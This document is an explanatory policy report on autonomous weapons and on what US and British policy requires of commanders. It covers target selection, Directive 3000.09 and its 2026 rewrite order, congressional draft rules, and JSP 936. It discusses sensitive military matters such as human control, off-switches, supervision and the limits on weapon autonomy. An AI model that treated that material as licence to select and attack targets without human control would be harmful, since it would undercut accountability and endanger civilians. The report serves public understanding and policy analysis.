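# Policy guidance for commanders who use autonomous weapons, and the case for meaningful human control as a standard

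## What is an autonomous weapon, and why does a commander need policy as well as law?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person launches it or switches it on, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a stored description of a type of target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls this description a "target profile". A landmine meets the ICRC's definition, so an autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence (AI).

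Armed forces have fielded weapons with autonomous functions for decades. They typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always under the supervision of an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees militaries moving away from these practices as they bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

The commander authorises the use of a weapon and is responsible for it, while the operator activates, watches or steers it. With an autonomous weapon, nobody has to approve the strike, so most of the human judgement in the attack lies in the commander's decision to use the weapon. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds that decision but leaves much unspecified, so national policy and military orders have to provide further guidance.

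### Who selects the target

Much of the debate borrows its definitions from the US Department of Defense. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, classifies a weapon mainly by the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that technical sophistication matters much less.

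In this scheme, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is not a discrete group, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons still include some that sound autonomous, such as "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch.

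An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one whose operator can watch it and stop an attack. It is still autonomous because it can fire without approval.

In public debate these distinctions usually appear as positions relative to a decision "loop":

| US category | Loop phrase | Who selects the target | Operator's role after activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | The operator | Varies; some missiles allow no recall | Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
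| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | The weapon | Watches and can stop an attack | Ship-defence gun in automatic mode, with the crew watching |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Human out of the loop | The weapon | Cannot watch or intervene | Munition that searches an area for radars |

The loop phrases are convenient but cause confusion. None of them appears in the directive's definitions. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a nonexistent US requirement for a human in the loop. The phrases also mean little until somebody names the task. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, gave the example of a toaster and a landmine, which both run with the human out of the loop but carry quite different risks. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that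 the idea has outlived its usefulness as systems have become more complex. A commander can usually get a clearer answer by asking who selected the target.

### Harpy and Phalanx

The Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is an Israeli loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that circles in search of a target and destroys itself in the attack. According to *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, it surveys a large area of land after launch until it detects an enemy radar signal, then flies into the source and explodes. It needs no radio link to an operator, but its design prevents it from flying beyond a set period or outside set boundaries. The person who launches it therefore knows the type of target and the area, but not which radar it will hit or whether it will find one.

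In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could find no other operational weapon of this kind. But in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at short range against incoming missiles. Tom Watts, in evidence to the same inquiry, said that in automatic mode it can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision, and can reportedly track up to six targets at once. Crews use such a mode because a missile may arrive faster than a person can approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz noted that the operator of a defensive system of this type may be unable to prevent a mistaken engagement, but can shut the system down before it makes another.

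The British Ministry of Defence called Phalanx "automated" in a doctrine publication that it has since withdrawn. It reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", and Enemark thinks the ministry could say it operated no lethal autonomous weapons because it used the word in this sense. Under the American definition, Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon.

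A weapon's classification depends on how its crew uses it as well as on what it can do. With the automatic mode on and a sailor at the console, Phalanx is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the crew kept that mode off and chose each incoming missile themselves, they would be using it as a semi-autonomous weapon. If they left the automatic mode on with nobody at the console, it would in practice be an unsupervised autonomous weapon, whatever its designers had intended. Similarly, if a crew drew the Harpy's search boundaries so tightly around one known radar that it could find no other, the attack would come close to the American description of a semi-autonomous one.

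Some air-to-air missiles already depend on this kind of restriction. The missile flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and homes in on whatever meets its parameters. It attacks only the intended aircraft because the pilot has followed procedures that keep everything else out of the seeker's field of view. The Pentagon classifies the missile as semi-autonomous because of those procedures.

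The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the aircraft can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target, which Just Security interprets as semi-autonomous use of a potentially autonomous weapon. Disputes arise when outsiders cannot see which mode a force chose. A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone being used in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts called this use fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

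### What the commander approves

A pilot who fires at a chosen aircraft knows what the missile should hit, and roughly where and when. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, and probably will not know in advance which object will trigger the strike, when, or what will be near it. The legal judgement therefore has to come earlier. In the ICRC's view, the commander must assess at activation every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, and allow for any change he or she could reasonably foresee.

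Before a commander releases a radar-hunting munition over a valley for two hours, she has to be satisfied that any radar it might attack there belongs to the enemy's forces and does not, for example, guide civilian aircraft. She also has to consider who may be near each radar, and whether her answers will still hold at the end of the two hours. Enemark objects to the Harpy on this last point because it apparently cannot call off its attack if people unexpectedly come close to the radar.

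The ICRC concludes that such an assessment is possible only under strict limits. Fewer things can change if the weapon flies briefly over a small area and attacks only targets whose legal status is stable. A warship or a military radar remains a military objective from one hour to the next, but a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they are using it. A sensor that recognises the truck's shape cannot detect whether soldiers or fleeing civilians are inside.

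Cruise missiles already involved a gap between decision and impact. A missile may fly for several hours, and the people who launched it may have no live view of the target when it lands. But they chose the target or the place, whereas the people who launch a Harpy don't know what it will hit or where.

Lawyers also disagree about when an "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins when the weapon is activated, since that is the last point at which a person can make the assessments the law requires. Others would say it begins when the weapon selects a target.

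### AI that advises a person

An AI decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a person, who then decides. It may strongly influence an attack, but a person still approves each target, and the weapon used may be an ordinary artillery shell. The ICRC therefore excludes such software from its definition of autonomous weapons. A drone that uses AI to take off, navigate and land is likewise not an autonomous weapon if people select the targets and decide to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that, as of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon was using any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) inside an autonomous weapon.

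The distinction is clear on paper but can be hard to maintain in a busy headquarters. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and an officer who approves every proposal in a few seconds may be adding little judgement. Software that plans and carries out several steps by itself, which the company Scale AI markets as "agentic warfare", is even harder to classify. Just Security found it unclear where such software would fall under the Pentagon's current definitions.

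### The rules the commander must apply

The same legal rules apply to an autonomous weapon as to a rifle. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. They may not target civilians unless those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. They also may not target soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require commanders to do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Calling off an attack is hard if nobody can recall the weapon. The ICRC argues that the law may require a commander to use a different weapon if it would allow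 a person to step in and spare civilians.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to carry out a legal weapons review before a new weapon reaches a commander. The review determines whether using the weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews. A review considers the weapon's normal or expected use, so approving a munition for use against warships on the open sea does not approve it for use in a crowded harbour. The commander still has to judge the particular attack. The ICRC holds that the state must review the weapon again if machine learning later changes how it selects targets.

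Articles 86 and 87 of the same treaty cover command responsibility. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches of the law by the people under their command and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86, a superior may be responsible for a subordinate's breach if he knew of it, or had information that should have led him to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures within his power to stop it.

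Both articles deal with human subordinates, and Just Security describes a case that fits them badly. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones begin searching for them one by one. If the drones then strike something unlawfully, it is unclear whether or how command responsibility would apply to the officer who approved the original target.

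### From treaty to console

A commander receives direction from several layers. The top layer consists of treaties and customary law, the binding rules that arise from general practice states accept as law. This layer defines what no government or officer may permit, but it does not specify how long a loitering munition may fly or how large an area it may search. States also disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules, including whether those rules already require some form of human control.

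National policy determines which weapons a country will develop and field, who must approve them and what standard of human involvement they must meet. It binds only that country's own forces, and a government can change it far more quickly than it can change a treaty. In 2026, for instance, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. The armed services have to explain how to fight with each weapon, because national policy covers too many weapons to include that detail.

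Doctrine is a force's settled teaching on how it fights. For a ship-defence gun, doctrine can set out what the gun is for and how it works alongside the ship's other defences and friendly aircraft. Because doctrine is not written for a particular enemy or place, it has to leave the permissions for each operation to the rules of engagement.

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. They can be stricter than the law but never looser. In a busy strait, they might allow the gun's automatic mode only after a warning of missile attack. They don't usually specify who sits at its console.

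Unit procedures deal with that by setting out the checks before activation, the sector the gun may cover, who watches it and the signs that should make that person switch it off. As with the air-to-air missile, a procedure at this level can determine whether a weapon attacks only what a person chose. Even with good procedures, the commander still has to judge the situation on the day and set limits on the target types, area, duration and number of attacks.

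Anything left vague at one layer has to be settled at the layer below. If national policy asks for "appropriate" judgement and neither doctrine nor the rules of engagement explain the word, a ship's captain will have to decide what it means, possibly while a missile is approaching. The wording of national policy is therefore important, and there are three competing versions.

The proposed international standard of "meaningful human control" would require people to know enough about a weapon's use, and have enough influence over it, for the attack to count as their decision. The United States requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require manual control of the weapon. Britain's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", allows the kind of involvement to vary with the weapon and the situation.

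## What does US policy require of commanders, and how is it being rewritten?

The American wording comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. It binds the whole department and covers the design, testing, purchase and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the rewrite, told reporters that the rewrite was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24, mostly because it added ethical principles and a flowchart for officials and set up a new working group. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw no major new limits in the new version.

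The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Much of it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select their own targets. Yet the Pentagon still describes the policy differently. In 2026 a department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop, but the public text contains no such statement.

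Just Security infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of fully autonomous offensive weapons, and says it knows of no reports to the contrary. That may well be true, though the Pentagon has not said so directly. The directive's text would not stop senior officials from approving such a weapon.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones or mines, so it does not apply to a landmine that the ICRC counts as an autonomous weapon.

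### What the weapon must be able to do

The central rule requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't specify how much judgment is enough or when people must exercise it. An officer could exercise all of her judgment before launch, by choosing the place, time and type of target, and then have no further part in the attack.

A more concrete requirement is that a weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. A munition with no radio link cannot receive that input, so its designers would have to make it break off the attack.

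The controls must show trained operators which actions they must take and which the weapon will take. Operators also need feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For weapons that use AI, the directive adds the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behaviour. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring an off switch for every AI-enabled weapon, but it does not specify that a person must operate the switch.

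Testers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must look for behaviour that its designers did not foresee, and confirm that engineers can reprogram its algorithms quickly. Later software changes require more tests to check that the safety features still work. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for further testing.

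The directive's broad view of failure includes jamming, decoys, coding errors and crew mistakes. It aims to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states explicitly that minimising failure does not mean never attacking anything. That is a reasonable position for an armed force, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

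Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* described an October report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. The surveyed projects included weapons for recognising targets and for defeating camouflage.

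### Who approves it, and which weapons skip the review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

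The early review mainly covers design and plans. Officials check that the weapon can keep to limits of time and area, that its design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the later review, developers must have demonstrated that training, doctrine and controls allow people to exercise appropriate judgement. There must also be a system for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

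Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous ones.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel.
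- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming.

Phalanx fits the second group when it defends a crewed ship against missiles with a sailor supervising. A munition that hunts for radars fits none of the groups. The exemption covers only the senior review, so an exempt weapon still has to meet the design rule, pass its tests and undergo a legal review.

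An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. A service that wanted its radar-hunting munition to attack artillery as well would probably have to seek approval again. The directive does not define how large a change must be to require a new review, which will be awkward for weapons that receive frequent software updates.

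The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The one-sentence provision sets no time limit. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and use it lawfully.

### What reaches the commander in the field

Almost all the requirements so far bind programme offices, testers and officials in Washington. Their work should give a ship's captain or a brigade commander a weapon with understandable controls and a record of tests, but she cannot redesign it. The part of the directive that applies directly to commanders is much shorter.

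Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must do so "with appropriate care". They must also follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The captain already had to obey all of those, so the only addition is "appropriate care", which is also undefined.

Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, have a more specific duty to use each weapon in keeping with its design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine and approval. This is probably the most useful provision for people in the field, because it limits each weapon to uses that its record supports. If testers tried a drone only over open desert, a commander who wants to send it into a town should at least ask whether there is evidence that it works there.

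Combatant commanders must also ensure that, without specific approval, nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. Suppose the Pentagon has fielded an attack drone as a semi-autonomous weapon whose operators approve every target by radio, and the enemy begins jamming the radio. The drone's software could be changed to let it choose targets alone, and the local commander may have strong reasons to want this, but she cannot authorise it herself. The request must go to the senior reviewers, or to the deputy secretary for a waiver.

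A similar problem could arise with Phalanx. The gun is exempt from the senior review partly because an operator supervises it, so a captain who left it in automatic mode with nobody at the console would arguably need new approval.

A commander can respect these limits only if she knows them. The directive makes the armed services responsible for training and requires them to check periodically that operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. It does not list the facts that a unit should receive, such as how long a munition may search, how often the weapon mistakes one object for another, or what should make a commander switch it off.

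### Why "appropriate" has no definition

The omission is deliberate. The US mission to the United Nations explained in a 2016 statement that the right level of human judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Just Security, which describes the statement, adds that the level also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail.

For example, the crew of a ship under missile attack on the open sea may have only seconds to act, and their most valuable decision may be when to turn on the automatic mode. An officer who has several hours to plan a strike near a town should do far more. A single fixed procedure strict enough for that strike could leave the ship defenceless, while one that let the crew act in time would be reckless near the town.

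Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected in 2023 that the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined and asks for human judgement where it should ask for meaningful human control. A person can exercise judgement once, at launch, and have no influence afterwards, whereas "control" suggests that the person keeps some influence or has at least set firm limits in advance. Because "appropriate" is undefined, anyone outside the Pentagon will find it hard to show that a particular weapon falls short of the standard.

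American officials had in effect replied in 2016, when they defended the flexible wording. Horowitz has since told NOTUS that the current version was written to be adaptable to new technologies. The policy also requires testing, training and review, so it does not rely on the adjective alone.

This is a good argument against a single definition for all weapons, but a much weaker one against settling the meaning for each weapon once officials know what it attacks and where it will operate. The senior reviewers already have to verify that people can exercise appropriate judgement when the force uses the weapon as planned. But the directive does not require them to write down what that judgement consists of, or to send that description to the commander who will need it.

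### Does approval survive if the tanks scatter?

The weakness appears when a target changes between launch and attack. In the earlier example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against tanks its scouts saw twenty minutes before. At launch, the brigade commander seems to comply with the policy, because she has selected a specific target group and is using the swarm as a semi-autonomous weapon.

If a drone or another sensor has followed each tank since the commander gave her approval, one could persuasively argue that the scattered tanks are still the vehicles she chose. Without such tracking, the swarm can only search for things that look like those tanks, which the directive's definition of a target group excludes.

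The commander might have confined the search to the valley where the scouts saw the formation. That would reduce the risk of hitting the wrong tank, but it wouldn't restore her original choice. According to Just Security, such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgement, even inside a fixed area, and the Pentagon should clarify how tightly bounded a target group must be.

On the most natural reading, her approval lapses unless something has kept track of the tanks. The design rule also suggests that the drones should stop, because a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the limits the commander intended has to break off or go back to an operator. But her intention may be unclear. If she meant "that column, on that road", the drones should turn back or check with an operator. If she meant every enemy tank within five kilometres for the next half hour, the drones would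 still be doing what she wanted. But that would be an autonomous attack, and a swarm approved only for semi-autonomous use would need new approval to carry it out.

The strike could be lawful even after the approval under US policy had lapsed, because an enemy tank is a military objective whether or not it is in formation. But the commander's legal assessment is also out of date. She considered the danger to civilians around a column on open ground, not around a tank that has taken cover beside a farmhouse. The drones might also come across an ally's tank of the same model, or a crew that is trying to surrender.

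Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, was easier in this respect. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then identify and prioritise targets and complete the attack even if they lost the radio signal. The operator's choice stays valid because a parked aircraft is unlikely to move in the last few moments, whereas a tank crew that expects an attack will not stay in place for twenty minutes.

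### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December 2026, no revised directive could be found in public, so the 2023 text is the last known public version. The Pentagon may have finished a newer one without publishing it, and commanders' duties under any such version are unknown.

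The memorandum, which generally aims to speed up the adoption of AI, gives only a rough idea of what the revision should contain. The revision must account for rapidly changing capabilities and ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. AI systems must also be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. This definition could support a strong role for operators, but it does not specify that a person must approve an attack or be able to stop it.

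The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, so the president did not tell the Pentagon whether to keep or drop its central design rule. He also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so the public may never see all of the new guidance.

*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) presents the memorandum as a response to a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which opposed the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum bars any company from being able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on, and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers.

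Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, responded to the planned revision by writing to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what the department was considering. He fears that the Pentagon will move too quickly and take people out of the decision to kill. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Both may have a point. Armed forces have good reason to reject a weapon that fails, but a commander can still give too little thought to using a weapon that reliably attacks everything matching its target profile.

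Others want the directive to cover more systems. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The current directive covers only weapon systems, so an officer may be choosing from a list of targets produced by software that is exempt from its tests and reviews. The proposal would close that gap, but it would also subject a large amount of headquarters software to a process written for missiles and drones.

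### A new command for autonomous warfare

While the directive was overdue, the Pentagon began building an organisation to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Each armed service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

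A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress does not act, the officials in charge of the project believe Hegseth can delegate his existing powers. Their 30 November memo describes the command's mission as building affordable uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and maintaining the combat power they provide.

The Autonomous Warfare Command would be hard to place in the 2023 directive, which mostly separates the organisations that develop weapons from the commanders who use them. Special Operations Command is the only combatant command the directive names among the developers. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it too might both develop weapons and direct their use. A revised directive would have to settle which duties the new command takes on and ensure that the people responsible for fielding drones quickly are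 not the only ones judging whether the drones are ready. The existing senior review offers some protection, as long as urgent-need waivers remain rare.

### What Congress may add

Congress could put parts of the directive into law, which would make them harder for a future defence secretary to remove. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence authorisation bill that includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of such weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

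The Pentagon's directive requires that a weapon's design allow people to exercise appropriate human judgement. The Senate committee's draft uses the same phrase but would require the department to ensure that its personnel exercise that judgement. It would also require that the design and use of these systems let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

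The draft then gives some content to those phrases. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and give those operators enough data to do it;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, with fail-safes that permit manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

These rules could change what a commander is allowed to use. The directive treats operator supervision as a feature of some autonomous weapons, whereas the draft appears to require it for every system it covers. That requirement would be hard to meet with a munition like the Harpy, which has no radio link after launch, unless lawmakers accepted limits set before launch as supervision. In a case like the scattered tanks, investigators could use the records to find out what the swarm was searching for when it fired.

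The committee also wanted a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful to commanders because they can expose a fault before it kills anyone. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing would have to check that the weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. A separate provision would ban the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

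NOTUS noted that even this draft does not explain what an appropriate level of judgement would look like in a particular attack. The draft gives operators better tools but barely changes the standard for using them. Horowitz nevertheless sees legislation as an opportunity to establish that people make the decision to use force.

The draft also called for a robotics and autonomous systems command, which could give Hegseth's project the legal basis it needs. The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. The Senate committee's June provisions on human responsibility may not have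 survived negotiations between the two chambers, and they will bind commanders only if they become law.

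## What do Britain, Australia, NATO and other states tell their commanders?

Most of the Pentagon's directive addresses the people who develop and test weapons, and Britain and Australia wrote their policies for much the same readers. One practical way to compare the policies is by what a commander could do differently after reading each one. Suppose an officer's superiors want her to release a radar-hunting loitering munition near a town. She needs to know what conditions it has been tested in, how large an area she may let it search and for how long, who must agree, and what would justify refusing to use it.

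### Britain's 2022 wording

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". People can provide that involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operational parameters beforehand. An officer who sets a munition's search area and flight time, and then has no contact with it, could therefore satisfy the policy.

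The ministry argues that requiring real-time supervision could hamper its forces, for example when a ship faces hypersonic missiles. It prefers to decide the degree of autonomy and the type of human control case by case.

An annex states that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and no intention of developing them. The surrounding text suggests that the phrase means weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement, so what the statement rules out depends on what the ministry considers appropriate. Phalanx in automatic mode could fall outside the definition, because its crew decide when to switch it on.

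The ethical principles attached to the policy contain its most useful passage for a commander. A duty holder, who is formally answerable for activities that could put lives at risk, should not accept responsibility for an AI system unless satisfied that he or she can exercise control in proportion to its risks. This gives an officer in that position grounds to refuse a weapon. Another principle requires people to understand the systems they use, which may include knowing how they fail and where not to use them. The policy doesn't specify who must give officers that information.

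Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign gave an early reaction in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, published by Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews. They welcomed the ministry's acceptance that some weapons would be unacceptable, but objected that its phrase "could mean almost anything". They wanted the policy to mention control over how long a weapon operates and how far it ranges, as well as users' understanding of its target profiles. They also noted that the ministry had taken no position on machines that fire at people. Article 36's managing director sat on the ministry's ethics panel, but the panel had no part in writing the policy on autonomous weapons.

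The criticism was largely fair in 2022, because the ministry relied on "operational parameters" without naming any. But a flexible standard can still have substance. Enemark, who urged the ministry to adopt a specific concept of meaningful human control, accepts that different weapons in different situations may need different kinds of control. The policy lacked a method for deciding which kind a particular attack required.

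### What Parliament asked for

In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked how the ministry would expand on the phrase to give officers operational guidance on acceptable weapons, practices and uses. According to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Baroness Goldie replied for the ministry that officials were still exploring how to put the policy into effect, and that this work would include elaborating on the phrase.

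Her reply also described one way that limits reach the armed forces. Serving military lawyers review new weapons, and their assessments feed into the usage instructions and authorities for each system. A British officer would probably learn from those instructions whether she may release her munition near a town. If so, the most practical guidance is specific to each weapon, with the general policy only as a starting point.

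UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* summarises the findings of a House of Lords committee's inquiry into AI in weapon systems. In December 2023, the committee argued that ministers could write a definition of autonomous weapons that would remain valid as technology changed. Its definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon was close to the American definition of an autonomous one. The committee also asked for training that would enable operators to override a weapon, and for thresholds that would trigger a new legal review when a weapon learned or changed.

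In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), UK ministers refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. They argued that others would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which would threaten British defence interests. They also objected that the committee's definition was based on what a weapon could do, without considering the controls on it, so it might include a system whose controls prevented it from ever acting autonomously.

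The objection about controls has some merit, since a crew can use the same gun in several modes. But without a definition, people outside the ministry can't easily test the promise that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons.

The response was more helpful in defining the terms. "Context" covers a weapon's purpose, its physical and digital surroundings, the likely threats and the risks of its behaviour. A battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban area. "Human involvement" covers every point in a system's life at which authorised and qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit it. This includes testing and training before use, setting parameters and monitoring performance during use, and investigating what happened and updating the software afterwards.

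An officer who read this would learn that she should expect to keep tighter control near a town than a captain would at sea, but not how much of that control she must exercise herself. The government counts the decisions of designers, testers and lawyers as human involvement, so a weapon could have a great deal of human involvement before she sees it.

Ministers agreed that people need proper training before they operate or command autonomous weapons. They were considering licences for military AI operators, with regular recertification where appropriate. They also accepted that lawyers should repeat the legal review if an update materially changed a weapon, but they set no threshold for what counts as material.

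### The rules in JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence published the promised detail in November 2024 in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually known as JSP 936. This Joint Service Publication sets rules for the whole ministry and the armed forces. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice.

The cover note softens this considerably by describing the publication as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Organisations that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry also declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, in its view, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does.

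JSP 936 bases British policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. Campaigners prefer the same phrase, but Britain has not set a test for when control is meaningful.

The publication does require a written account of where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible, for every agreed context in which a force will use a system. If the context changes, it requires a re-examination of how people exercise control. The American directive requires no such account, so on this point the British rule is clearly better for a commander. If the account was written for open country, she could point out that it does not cover the attack near the town.

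JSP 936 also covers a system's "operational design domain", meaning the surroundings and circumstances for which engineers designed the AI. Testers must show how the AI performs across that domain, including at its edges, and that it behaves safely outside it. Risk owners and operators must then receive a clear description of the operating context. The system must also have limits on its behaviour, which may apply to area, time or function.

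This partly addresses the campaigners' complaint, since area and time were among the things they found missing, but it leaves the actual limits to each project. The ministry also warns that AI may make errors even under its intended conditions, so a commander cannot treat the description as a guarantee.

Once a system is in use, people must monitor its performance and its surroundings. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until somebody at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The officer would have a clear instruction to stop using her munition if it began diving at civilian transmitters. Her decision would be harder if the munition had made no mistakes so far but was flying over streets unlike anything in its tests.

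### Who is responsible in Britain

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system passes from development to operational use, the officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. The organisations' executive boards must send an annual statement of ethical assurance to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

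The level of approval required depends on the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. An organisation can usually approve minor and moderate cases itself, while major cases go to a central committee. Severe and critical cases go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that contributes to "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, receives special attention.

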